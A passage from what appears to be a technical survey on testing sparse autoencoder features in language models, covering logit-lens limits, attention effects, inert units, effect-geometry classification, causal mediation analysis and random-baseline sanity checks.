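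The logit lens is least reliable for features in early layers because they have the most computation ahead of them. The shift from input features to output features with depth may therefore be partly a result of the method. Measuring the change in the model's full output distribution would help show how much of the shift comes from the method.

The logit lens is also harder to interpret in Gemma-2 because the model uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute logits. An early feature that represents the current word "primary" may have a decoder vector close to that word's embedding, in which case the logit lens will list "primary" whether or not the feature promotes it.

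Liu and Deng show how much this matters by comparing Gemma-2 with Llama-3.1-8B, which uses separate embedding and unembedding tables. For each feature, they checked the set of tokens whose embeddings best match the encoder vector and the set that the logit lens gives for the decoder vector. They called a set coherent if its tokens were spelled alike, had similar embeddings and stood out clearly from the rest of the vocabulary.

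In Gemma-2, both methods found many coherent features in the early and late layers and fewer in the middle. In Llama, the encoder vectors of early features often gave a coherent set, but their decoder vectors almost never did. Encoder vectors stopped giving coherent sets after about the first third of the model, and by the final layer more than half of the decoder vectors gave one. Early features in Llama therefore recognize particular tokens, but a score based only on decoder vectors would probably miss them. Arad and colleagues tested only Gemma-2.

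The exact percentages depend on the thresholds Liu and Deng chose, but the changes with depth are more reliable. The ranking of layers by their share of coherent decoder sets hardly changed when they made the thresholds much stricter or looser.

### Describing features by their outputs

The usual way to label an SAE feature is to show a language model the texts that most activate the feature and ask what they have in common. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also described features using the tokens they promote, and revived many dead features by writing prompts around those tokens. They concluded, according to Arad and colleagues, that a description works better if it covers both what activates a feature and what the feature does to the output.

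For the feature in layer 18, such a description might be "fires on 'contact' and promotes 'lenses'". This description makes two claims that a researcher can test separately. A one-word label can lead readers to treat evidence for one claim as evidence for the other.

These output descriptions can have the same weakness as the output score when they rely on the logit lens. According to Liu and Deng, Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tried matching encoder vectors with token embeddings, but dropped this method because it gave worse descriptions. The results for Llama suggest that the method is worth keeping for early layers, at least in models with separate tables. A researcher can avoid the logit lens by steering the feature and listing the tokens whose logits rise most.

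### Features that redirect attention

Some features have no coherent tokens at either end but still affect the computation. One way they can do this is by changing which positions an attention head reads from. A head computes two vectors at every position, a query and a key. The score between one position's query q and another position's key k is

s = q · k / √n,

where n is the length of each vector. The head then converts the scores into shares of its attention. If one key scores 4 and the only other key scores 1, the first gets 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 95%.

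When an SAE feature is active, it adds a multiple of its decoder vector to the activation vector, and the heads in the next layer compute their queries and keys from the result. Liu and Deng multiplied each feature's normalized decoder vector by a head's query and key matrices to see how the feature would affect the head's queries and keys. They then calculated the score between every pair of features and converted the scores into shares. They used only the weights of the model and the SAE, without running the model on any text.

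A query specialist gives more than 95% of its attention in at least one head to the ten keys it attends to most. A key hub receives, on average, more than 25% of the attention of the ten queries that attend to it most. Both kinds of specialist appeared at every depth in all three models studied, which were two sizes of Gemma-2 and one Llama model.

To check these predictions on real text, Liu and Deng ablated the features on the prompts that activated them most. As in their test of logits, they compared each specialist with a matched ordinary feature. Ablating a query specialist typically changed the predicted attention pattern 43 to 2,161 times as much as ablating the matched feature, depending on the model and layer. For key hubs, the ratio was 9 to 37.

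This is strong evidence that the features influence attention in the next layer. It doesn't show whether the change in attention affects the model's answer, since a head can attend to a different position and still output similar information. To test this, a researcher could replace the head's attention weights with those from the ablated run, leave everything else unchanged and measure the logits.

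In Gemma-2 and the later layers of Llama, features without coherent output tokens tended to have stronger attention scores than features with them. A study that keeps only features with coherent output tokens will therefore tend to leave out those that direct attention most strongly.

### Units that steer but never fire

Unlike detectors that have no effect, some units can steer the model but do not activate when their concept is present. Bal calls these units "causally inert", a slightly misleading name because some of them steer very well. The SAE units that share a line between two opposite features belong to this group.

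Bal describes another way for a unit to stay inactive. Some SAEs keep only the k largest values on each input and set the rest to zero. If k is 2 and the three highest values are 5.0, 4.1 and 4.0, the unit with 4.0 is set to zero. A unit whose value always falls just short of the k largest never fires, even if its decoder vector points in exactly the right direction. In Bal's toy model, whether one such unit fired depended on the computer that ran the experiment, because tiny rounding differences determined whether its value was among the k largest.

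The paper's abstract reports that up to 77% of the features that passed a standard check in a poorly trained SAE were inert. The check requires a cosine of at least 0.90 between a decoder vector and the true feature. But the 77% refers to 17 of 22 matched pairs, and the main text identifies only one of those 17 as having passed the check. When Bal repeated the experiment with stricter control over randomness, 18 features passed and 3 of them (17%) were inert.

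Bal also audited a published SAE for GPT-2 Small on 83 concepts, using eight prompts that contained each concept and eight that didn't. Because the true features of a real model are unknown, Bal used the difference in mean activation between the two sets of prompts instead. Only seven concepts had a matching decoder vector, even with the required cosine lowered to 0.5, and one of the seven matching units never fired on its concept. Seven units are far too few to estimate how common the problem is.

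The units that did fire often had unspecific effects. Bal divides an ablation's effect on the intended concept by its average effect on the other concepts, so a ratio of 1 means that the ablation damaged its target no more than it damaged the others on average. The median ratio was 1.63 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 5.34). The audit also found that one unit was the closest match for eight of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The unit may have a very general role, or the prompts may have shared something besides their topics, but it would be a mistake in either case to call it an astronomy feature.

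Before any ablation, Bal recommends a quick check of how often the unit fires when the SAE runs on inputs that contain the concept. If the unit never fires, an ablation effect of zero doesn't show what it can do. This check is useful for any feature because it distinguishes a feature that fires without affecting the output from one that was never active during the test.

### Choosing the next test

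Once a researcher has checked whether the feature was active, the remaining explanations require different experiments. More than one explanation can apply to the same feature.

| Pattern | Possible cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Fires without effect | Other features carry the same information | Ablate them together, and compare the damage with that from ablating an equal number of random features. |
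| Fires without effect | Later components compensate | Measure the feature's direct effect, then repeat the ablation with the suspected backups removed. |
| Fires without effect | The effect is limited to a few outputs | Measure each relevant class or token separately, and compare the full output distributions. |
| Fires without effect | The feature redirects attention | Compare attention with and without the feature, then transfer only the changed attention weights and measure the output. |
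| Fires without effect | The test prompts don't call for the feature | Repeat the ablation in contexts where the detected property should change the answer. |
| Fires without effect | The model doesn't use the feature | Patch the feature between inputs that differ in the detected property. If only a patch of the whole activation vector changes the output, and the other causes are ruled out, this is the best explanation. |
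| Acts, but no input found | The corpus lacks the trigger | Write prompts around the promoted tokens, and run input optimization from several starting points. |
| Acts, but no input found | The feature fires before the word it promotes | Collect passages in which that word comes next, and record the feature's value on the preceding tokens. |
| Acts, but no input found | The SAE's encoder sets the value to zero | Record the value before the encoder applies its cutoff, and check whether an opposite concept uses the same unit. |
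| Acts, but no input found | The direction is dormant | Measure how much ordinary activation vectors vary along the decoder vector, and steer only within that range. |
| Acts, but no input found | Strong steering disrupts the model in general | Plot the effect against strength, with random directions of the same size for comparison. |
| Fires on one concept and promotes another | The second concept usually follows the first | Use texts in which it doesn't, such as "contact the office" for a feature that promotes "lenses". |
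| Fires on one concept and promotes another | The encoder and decoder vectors point in different directions | On texts about each concept, measure how far the activation vectors extend along the decoder vector. |
| Fires on one concept and promotes another | The feature combines a detector with an unrelated lever | Split the direction into its parts, and patch each part separately. |
| Fires on one concept and promotes another | One of the labels is wrong | Test the input label on near-miss texts. For the output label, steer the feature and list the tokens whose logits rise most. |

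## Testing whether a feature's effect holds across contexts

Most of the tests described so far produce an average effect over a set of prompts. An average can show that a feature has an influence, but not that its effect is stable, meaning similar in each context, because very different sets of effects can have the same average.

### What an average can hide

Suppose that removing a feature changes the logits of "Paris" and "Rome", in that order, by these amounts on two prompts:

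| Feature | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Unrelated effects | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) | (−1, −1) |
| Opposite effects | (−2, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |

The first two features have the same average, although the second never lowers both logits on the same prompt. Judged by its average, the third feature seems to do nothing, even though it changes the logit of "Paris" by 2 each time. Averaging the sizes of the changes would show that the third feature has an effect, but would give the second and third features the same score of 2.

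In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built steering vectors for 36 behaviours from seven types of prompt and tested them on two-choice questions in a chat version of Llama-2-7B. On average, the vectors from all seven prompt types raised the logit of the intended answer relative to the other answer. But steering had the opposite effect on about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

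Tan and colleagues reported similar reversals in 2024. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that part of the unreliability comes from the model's bias toward certain answer tokens, such as "A" over "B". Researchers can check for this by swapping the two answers' labels and rerunning the test.

Effects at different token positions can also cancel within one prompt. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) found that summing a connection's effects over all positions, without first taking absolute values, changed which connections ranked as most important.

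A feature's average effect can be clear but opposite to what its label suggests. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found directions in three models that detect a concept well but, on average, suppress it when added. A method for deciding when to reverse a direction's sign improved steering in 27 of 30 experiments.

### Comparing a feature's effects

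Hoang and colleagues developed Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA) to classify SAE features by how their effects vary. They remove the same feature in up to 64 contexts, each a prompt and a token position where the feature is active. As before, they measure the effect as F(ĥ − zⱼdⱼ) − F(ĥ), the output without the feature in the SAE's reconstruction minus the output with it. In context c, this difference is a list Δ(c) of the changes in every token's logit.

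The intervention always subtracts a multiple of the same decoder vector dⱼ. If the resulting changes in the logits point in different directions, the difference must come from what the later layers do in each context.

FEGA then divides each Δ(c) by its length, which leaves a unit vector v(c), and calculates the average cosine between contexts:

C = average of v(a) · v(b) over all pairs of different contexts a and b.

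In the two-prompt example, C is 1 for the consistent feature, 0 for the one with unrelated effects and −1 for the one with opposite effects. With more contexts, C alone is harder to interpret. If two effects point one way and two point exactly the opposite way, C is −0.33, although all four lie on the same line. FEGA therefore tests for several patterns in a fixed order and assigns the first that fits:

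1. **One direction.** C is at least 0.8.
2. **One line.** The effects lie close to a single line, with at least 15% of the contexts on each side.
3. **Several directions.** The contexts form two to four groups, each with an average cosine of at least 0.7.
4. **A few dimensions.** A space of two, three, four or eight dimensions accounts for at least 90% of the variation. Alternatively, two to four dimensions account for at least 80% of what remains after subtracting the average direction.
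5. **Diffuse.** The effects spread over many dimensions.
6. **Undefined.** None of these descriptions fits, even loosely.

Features with fewer than eight usable contexts get no label. The thresholds are conventions, so a C of 0.79 is not meaningfully different from a C of 0.81.

### Value-like and pointer-like features

In programming, a value is a piece of data and a pointer records where that data is stored. Hoang and colleagues call a feature value-like if it is tied to fixed information, such as the fact that Paris is in France. They call a feature pointer-like if it supports an operation, such as copying a word, on whatever the prompt contains.

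They used five tasks to find features of each kind:

- **Literal Sequence Copying** repeats part of a random list of words, and the model has to give the word that came next the first time.
- **Word Content** assigns labels to sets of trigger words, then asks for the label of a new list that contains one of those sets.
- **PrOntoQA** states rules about made-up categories, such as "every storpist is a stopin", and asks the model to complete one of them.
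- **Token Translation** gives several translated words and asks for another translation. It is a mixed case, because the prompt sets the task but the model must already know the word.
- **RAVEL** asks which country a city is in, which the model has to know from training.

Hoang and colleagues studied three SAEs, each with about 65,000 features, trained on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The ReLU SAE has the simple encoder described earlier, and the TopK SAE keeps only the largest values on each input. The Matryoshka Batch TopK SAE applies a similar limit across a batch of inputs and learns small dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

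From the first four tasks, they selected features that were active on at least 90% of the prompts, with a similar requirement within groups of related prompts. This gave 239 selections, with some features selected in more than one task. For RAVEL, they used a learned mask to choose which features to patch to change a city's country. None of the features selected from the first four tasks was in the RAVEL set.

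### Why a copying feature needn't promote any fixed token

Suppose a feature strengthens whichever word the model is about to copy. Removing it lowers the logit of "apple" by 3 when the answer is "apple", and does the same to "car" when the answer is "car". The correct answer's logit falls by 3 on every prompt, but averaged over 100 prompts with 100 different answers, each word's logit falls by 0.03, and C is 0.

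This feature has a stable role, but seeing it requires measuring the logit of the correct answer on each prompt instead of following one token across all the prompts. FEGA compares fixed tokens, so it would find no consistent direction. That result would be evidence against the claim that the feature promotes "apple", but not against the claim that it promotes the copied word.

Ablation confirmed that the pointer-like features matter. Hoang and colleagues removed each task's selected features on prompts the model had answered correctly. Removing five TopK features lowered accuracy on the copying task to 65.1%, while removing five control features with similar activity left it at 95.7% on average. On Word Content, removing nine TopK features lowered accuracy to 18.4%, compared with 93.6% for the controls. The ReLU features had the weakest effect on copying, where removing them left accuracy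 at 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the controls. These tests removed whole sets, so they don't show that every feature in a set was important.

The prompts used to test a copying feature should have many different answers. If the answer is always "apple", a copying feature looks the same as an "apple" feature.

### How often effects share a direction

The table gives the share of features in each class, with counts in brackets. The three smallest classes contain so few features that their percentages are rough. The "few dimensions" row also includes eight features with looser one-dimensional patterns.

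| Class | Pointer-like, all SAEs (239) | Value-like, ReLU (7,715) | Value-like, TopK (1,167) | Value-like, Matryoshka (1,750) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | 1.3% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| One line | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Several directions | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| A few dimensions | 1.3% | 14.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% |
| Diffuse | 31.0% | 24.1% | 23.7% | 25.8% |
| Undefined | 66.5% | 61.7% | 37.8% | 43.4% |

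Very few features of either kind pushed the logits in one consistent direction. This is more surprising for value-like features, since their information is supposed to be fixed. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a feature for France might favour other countries in one sentence and change the expected language in another. A single steering direction for "France" could therefore have side effects that depend on the sentence.

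The higher share of value-like features in the "few dimensions" row is weaker evidence than it looks, because eight effects can never span more than eight dimensions. Under FEGA's thresholds, even eight unrelated effects count as an eight-dimensional pattern, though 64 unrelated effects would not. The pointer-like features were active on nearly every prompt, so they had plenty of contexts, but many value-like features may have had barely enough. Another 8,750 features selected from RAVEL didn't have enough usable evidence to get a label. Comparing the two groups at the same number of contexts would remove this bias.

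The selection rules also differed. The RAVEL mask kept 12,900 features of the ReLU SAE, about a fifth of its dictionary, and many of these may have little to do with countries. All the results come from one layer of one model, so the exact shares probably won't carry over to other layers or models.

### Evidence from other SAE features

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found pointer-like behaviour in the same model. They studied features active on more than 10% of tokens. Many of these features come in pairs with nearly opposite decoder vectors. One pair in layer 12 seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

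Steering toward one member of such a pair often made the model write about the topic the feature had tracked in that text. A language model judged which member's examples each continuation matched. For the 11 best pairs, its judgment was inconclusive in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. A continuation tends to resemble its own text, which probably explains some of this gap. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that the features might have a general meaning that is hard to recognize.

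Features tied to a single word should be among the most likely to have a stable effect. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ablated thousands of these features in several models. In 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of one model and SAE, ablating them lowered the word's logit significantly more than ablating other features with similar activity. The average drop was 0.52 for numbers but 0.07 for names, so the direction of an effect can be fairly predictable even when its size is not.

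The size of the effect also depended on the SAE. Cho and colleagues compared features for the same 627 words from two kinds of SAE on the same Gemma models, and features from one kind tended to have larger effects on later layers. Researchers making a claim about the model, not just one SAE, should repeat the test with a second SAE.

### When firing persists but the effect weakens

A feature can respond in the same way to new wording while its effect on the output changes. Munigety (2026) tested this in *From Correlation to Cause*, using GPT-2 Small on the name task, where the answer is the name that appears only once. Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 features on layer 9 activations at the final token of 2,000 sentences from the task. For each of the 16 names used, at least one feature had an average value of 30 to 52 when that name was the answer, and at most 7 when that name was the repeated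 one.

The logit difference between the two names averaged 3.73 in the unmodified model. Removing one of the ten most selective features lowered it by 0.67 on average when that feature's name was the answer, and had almost no effect otherwise. A drop of 0.67 roughly halves the odds of the correct name over the other. Removing 15 features together lowered the average logit difference from 3.71 to 3.33 and left 98% of the answers correct.

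Munigety concludes that the features contribute to the answer but that the model can also reach it in other ways. The test with 15 features is less demanding than it sounds because the top ten features belong to ten different names, so on most prompts the model probably lost only one feature for the correct answer. Removing several features for the same name would test redundancy better.

The more selective features tended to have smaller effects (r = −0.56). Selectivity here is a feature's average value when its name is the answer divided by its average value when the name is repeated. A feature with values of 40 and 4 scores 10, and one with values of 40 and 0.125 scores 320, so a very high score mainly means the second value is close to zero.

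This correlation comes from only ten features, and its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.88 to 0.11. Without the features for "Eve" and "Sid", the correlation in the published data weakens to −0.24. The "Sid" feature's effect was 0.34 in this comparison but 0.85 in a later test with the original wording. The result is a good reason not to rank features by selectivity alone, but it doesn't establish that selective features generally have less influence.

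In the later test, Munigety changed the sentences in several ways. With new places and objects, the average effect of removing a feature fell only from 0.89 to 0.79. A larger change replaced the form "When Tom and Mary went to the cafe, Tom gave a book to" with "After Tom and Mary arrived at the cafe, it was Tom who handed a book to":

| Measure | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Range of average feature values | 28 to 52 | 27 to 44 |
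| Model's logit difference | 3.73 | 3.22 |
| Average effect of removing a feature | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| Effect for "Mary" | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Effect for "Sid" | 0.85 | 0.08 |

The features still perfectly distinguished sentences where their name was the answer from sentences without it. But their effects fell by about half, much more than the logit difference did. Other features may have carried more of the information in the new sentences, or later components may have compensated more. Measuring each feature's direct effect with both wordings would help separate these explanations.

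For each of eight new names, the most active feature was one of three that were not among the ten selected. A feature that seems to represent an answer may therefore represent only the names in the test.

A single independent researcher ran the study on one task, using one small model and a small SAE, so its exact numbers may not apply elsewhere. But even one clear case shows that a feature can be detected consistently across different wordings without having a consistent effect. Researchers therefore need to repeat the ablation whenever they change the wording.

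Test results can also depend on how researchers choose the new inputs. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that replacing one word with a synonym never switched off the features they targeted in Gemma-2-9B, while an optimized one-token change switched off about 90% of them.

### Choosing the contexts

The test prompts should vary everything that the claim covers. For a claim about names, a researcher could combine eight names with four sentence forms and write several prompts for each combination. The researcher could then see whether the effect changes with the name, the sentence form, or only certain combinations of the two. The prompts should include some names and sentence forms that the researcher did not use to choose the feature.

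The number of contexts tested also matters. If a feature has the opposite effect in 10% of contexts, a random sample of eight has a 43% chance of including none of them, compared with about 0.1% for a sample of 64. Researchers should report the average effect, the share of contexts where the effect reverses, and the results for each type of prompt.

Optimized prompts can add contexts that a corpus lacks, but 20 optimized prompts for one feature are not 20 independent contexts, because they all come from a search for high values of that feature and often share the same trigger. If an optimized prompt triples the feature's value, ablation also removes three times as much of the decoder vector. Reducing the feature's value by the same amount on every prompt makes the effects easier to compare.

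A better use of an optimized prompt is to find the tokens that activate the feature, put them into several kinds of ordinary sentences, and repeat the ablation in each. For a pointer-like feature, the sentences also have to contain the task the feature helps perform. For example, a string of tokens might activate a copying feature very strongly without containing anything to copy, and an ablation there could wrongly suggest that the feature has no effect.

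A model may use the same mechanism in two groups of contexts even if the results differ between them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu et al., 2026) tested five Pythia models on the same copying task with words of different frequencies. For each frequency range, an automated method searched for a circuit, a small set of connections that is enough to do the task. The circuits for rare and common words differed, but so did circuits from repeated searches within the same range. Connections found for one range also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

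The same method did find a difference in small models that Makou and colleagues had trained to follow two separate rules, so it can detect such differences. They didn't test individual features, but the same check applies to them. If different features seem to matter for rare and common words, a researcher should ablate both sets on both kinds of prompt. The results support two mechanisms only if each set matters clearly more on its own kind of prompt, and the difference is larger than the variation between repeated samples of the same kind of prompt.

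## Combining the evidence into a verdict

A feature can respond to French text and promote French words when steered, even if French text affects the output by another route. To show that the feature mediates the effect, a researcher has to connect the two experiments. Graham and colleagues illustrate the purpose of ContextBench with a prompt edit that raises a feature's activation and turns a refusal into compliance. The edit may have changed the answer through the feature or by some other route. Rerunning the edited prompt with the feature held at its old value would help distinguish these possibilities.

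This design comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides an effect among the paths that produce it. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) defines the quantities involved. One example is whether an employer treats men and women differently or only responds to differences in their qualifications.

### Four runs on one pair of prompts

The test needs an ordinary prompt and an edited version that raises the feature's activation. Input optimization can suggest the edit, but the researcher should choose it for its effect on the feature, before looking at the output. An edit that maximizes the change in output, like those in ContextBench's story task, will favour the strongest routes to the output, whether or not they involve the feature. The edit should also be fluent, and a limit on cross-entropy is a reasonable filter, since Graham and colleagues found that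 it had an absolute correlation of 0.94 with people's fluency ratings on a subset of their texts.

The researcher then runs the model four times. In this invented example, the output is the logit of "oui" minus the logit of "yes":

| Prompt | Feature value | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Its own value, m₀ | 0.5 |
| Edited | Its own value, m₁ | 3.5 |
| Edited | The old value, m₀ | 1.1 |
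| Original | The new value, m₁ | 2.0 |

The last two runs use the ordinary patching formula. If the edit raises the feature at several token positions, the researcher has to patch all of them, because the feature's effect at any unpatched position will count as an effect of other routes. Positions are easier to match if the two prompts have the same number of tokens.

Let Y(x, m) be the output for prompt x (0 for the original, 1 for the edited version) when the feature's value is m. The three effects are:

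total effect: TE = Y(1, m₁) − Y(0, m₀) = 3.5 − 0.5 = 3.0

natural direct effect: NDE = Y(1, m₀) − Y(0, m₀) = 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6

natural indirect effect: NIE = Y(0, m₁) − Y(0, m₀) = 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5

The direct effect is what the edit does when the feature can't respond to it. The indirect effect is what the feature's response does when nothing else changes. There are two ways to turn these into the feature's share of the total:

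1 − NDE/TE = 1 − 0.6/3.0 = 80%

NIE/TE = 1.5/3.0 = 50%

"Natural" means that each prompt keeps its own value of the feature, rather than one the researcher sets for all prompts. In Pearl's example, a patient takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and the drug works for that patient only with aspirin. The drug has no direct effect if the patient's aspirin stays at its untreated level of zero, but it does have a direct effect if the patient has to take a fixed dose of aspirin with or without the drug. Clamping a feature to the same number on every prompt can change the result in the same way.

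In medicine, natural effects are hard to measure because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, notes that controlled experiments can't in general estimate these effects, even when researchers can randomize both the treatment and the mediator. Language models avoid this problem because the same prompt gives the same logits each time, apart from small numerical differences, so a researcher can measure all four outputs on one pair of prompts.

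### Why the shares are 80% and 50%

The two shares differ because the feature has a larger effect on the edited prompt than on the original. Raising the feature from m₀ to m₁ adds 1.5 to the logit difference on the original prompt and 2.4 on the edited prompt. This could happen if, for example, the edit also makes later attention heads attend more to the position where the feature is active.

The total effect is 3.0. The feature alone produces 1.5, the rest of the edit alone produces 0.6, and the remaining 0.9 appears only when both change. The feature's share is 80% if it includes this 0.9 and 50% if it doesn't. In Pearl's terms, 80% of the effect is "owed to" mediation, meaning it would disappear if the feature didn't respond, and 50% is "explained by" mediation, meaning the feature's response is enough to produce it.

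Pearl (2011), in *The Mediation Formula*, works through a medical case with a much larger gap. A drug raises the share of patients with a certain enzyme from 40% to 75%. The cure rates are:

| | With the enzyme | Without the enzyme |
|---|---|---|
| With the drug | 80% | 40% |
| Without the drug | 30% | 20% |

The drug raises the overall cure rate by 46 percentage points. If it did not affect the enzyme, it would still raise the rate by 32 points, so 30% of its effect depends on the enzyme. But without the drug, the same increase in the enzyme would raise the rate by only 3.5 points, less than 8% of the drug's effect. The enzyme mostly helps the drug work and does little alone. A feature can have the same role, and reporting only the 30% figure would probably give the wrong impression of it.

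The gap can be in either direction, as two extreme cases show. In both, the edit raises the logit difference from 0.5 to 3.5, as before.

| Case | Edited prompt, old feature value | Original prompt, new feature value | 1 − NDE/TE | NIE/TE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The output needs the feature and another change | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 0% |
| The feature and another route are each enough | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0% | 100% |

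In the second case, the direct and indirect effects are each 3.0, so they add up to twice the total. A backup that takes over when a feature fails can produce this pattern. Reporting both shares therefore gives information about how the feature works with the rest of the model that their average would hide.

The two shares also depend on which prompt is the baseline. If the researcher treats the edited prompt as the original and undoes the edit, the same four outputs give 50% for the first share and 80% for the second, so a report should state which prompt was the baseline.

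Shares can also be meaningless when two routes oppose each other. Suppose an edit raises the logit difference by 3 directly, but also raises a feature that lowers it by 2.5. The total effect is 0.5, so the feature's share is −500% by either measure. Pearl describes a similar case, a birth-control pill suspected of causing blood clots directly while preventing some by preventing pregnancies. It is safer to report the three effects in logits, average each one over many pairs of prompts, and calculate the shares from the averages. Averaging the shares gives far too much weight to pairs with a total effect near zero.

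### Misleading directions can pass

The joint test can't establish mediation without further checks. In the three-unit network that copies its input, the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 scores 100% on both measures.

Patching the whole component that contains the direction reveals the problem. The direction lies entirely within the first two hidden units. Patching only the direction from an input of 5 into an input of 1 raises the output by 4, but patching both units gives the hidden values (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1. Cancellation inside a component can cause a similar mismatch, so a mismatch doesn't prove there is an error.

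The researcher should also compare the patched vectors with the natural distribution. In the joint test, this check applies to the third and fourth runs, which each combine a feature value from one prompt with everything else from another. Some distance from natural vectors is unavoidable, so the researcher needs a baseline. Grant and colleagues compare the natural distribution with itself. A similar baseline for the joint test is the distance between two separate samples of ordinary prompts with about the same feature value.

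A share above 100% is another warning sign. The direction that joins the detector and the lever in the French example scores 150% by both measures. Opposing routes can also push a share above 100%, so a share that high is a reason to split the direction into its parts and patch each one before rejecting it.

### Comparing the result with random networks

Even when an effect is large, the same procedure might find one at least as large in a system with nothing to discover. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the photographs' emotional content, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

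The proposed remedy is to repeat the entire analysis on B null models, which keep the structure of the original but lack the mechanism under study. If k of them give a result at least as large as the real one, then

p = (1 + k)/(B + 1).

With 20 null models, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048. With 100, it is 0.0099.

The choice of null model can change the conclusion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a test of probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative using activations from BERT, an older language model. They did much better than random guessing on every layer, but they did not do significantly better on any layer than probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When the task was predicting parts of speech, only the probes on BERT's middle layers did better than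 those on the random copies.

A random network can pass these tests because its activations still depend on which words are in the text, and the answer can often be predicted from those words. The probe's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that training gave BERT information about sentiment, though the result doesn't show that BERT lacks this information.

Randomizing all the weights is usually too easy a comparison for the joint test. A fully random model won't systematically favor "oui" after French text, so the total effect will be close to zero and the shares will be meaningless. Two other null models in the paper's list are more useful. One randomizes the weights only in the block of layers under study. The other keeps the model unchanged but shuffles the labels on the texts used to search for a French feature. In both cases, the researcher has to repeat the search as well as the final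 test, because much of the risk of a false positive comes from choosing the best of thousands of candidates.

This can take little compute, because shuffling labels requires no retraining and the researcher can reuse stored activations. The researcher can also use the stored results for bootstrapping, which means recalculating the average effect on many random resamples of the prompts to see how much it varies.

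### Comparing the result with partly random SAEs

A different baseline leaves the language model alone and randomizes part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three kinds of partly random SAE, mainly on Gemma-2-2B, and compared them with ordinary ones:

- In the first, the decoder vectors are random and never change.
- In the second, the encoder vectors are random and never change.
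- In the third, the decoder vectors start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting position.

The causal editing test used RAVEL, the benchmark in which changing a city's country should leave its other attributes unchanged. The headline scores were 0.73 for partly random SAEs and 0.72 for fully trained ones, but only the third kind of partly random SAE did this well. In the main comparison, SAEs with fixed random decoder vectors scored between 0.57 and 0.62, and one with a fixed random encoder scored 0.63.

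These lower scores are less impressive than they look. The RAVEL score averages two numbers, one for changing the intended attribute and one for leaving the others unchanged. An edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first and about 1 on the second, for an average of about 0.5.

The third kind of SAE is also less random than it sounds, because it can still learn something about the model. A cosine of 0.8 allows each decoder vector to turn by up to 37 degrees. If a useful direction is at right angles to the vector's starting direction, the vector can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction.

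The result still seriously weakens a high editing score as evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. RAVEL learns which features to patch from a dictionary of more than 70,000, and a large enough set of imperfect directions can apparently produce a high score. Automated labels didn't separate the SAEs well either. A language model's predictions of when features would fire had an accuracy of 0.90 for a fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the third kind.

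Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance in the activations. The fourth recovered 43%. They present their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

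A researcher studying a single feature can adapt the baseline by selecting the best "French" feature from a partly random SAE, using the same method as for the original feature, and running the joint test on it. Training one of these SAEs took about 12 hours on one GPU. If the two features do equally well, the original may still carry part of the effect of French text, because the joint test measures what happens along a direction regardless of its source. But the researcher shouldn't claim that the SAE has picked out a special unit of the model's computation.

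### Matching the claim to the kind of evidence

Random baselines help establish whether a result is real, but a real result can still support a weaker claim than the one a paper makes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model's refusals. If activations at one layer predict whether the model will refuse, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can say that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that the layer contains the only mechanism for refusal, or that the intervention will work on new kinds of prompt.

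Joshi and colleagues set a higher standard for claims about a single case, such as "without this feature, the model would have refused this prompt". They argue that such counterfactual claims require a causal model that specifies what stays fixed. This requirement is much easier to meet in a neural network than in most sciences. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the network itself as such a causal model, with activations as its variables. Once the researcher has defined the feature and the replacement value, rerunning the prompt with that value gives the counterfactual output. It remains uncertain whether the feature's label is accurate and whether the model can reach the patched state without intervention.

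The label also depends on which texts the researcher compares, as in the earlier case of French passages that were all about cooking. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing a feature on more sets of texts in which properties such as language and topic vary independently. The same problem affects the edits in the joint test. If every edit makes the text both French and more formal, the feature may carry only the effect of formality.

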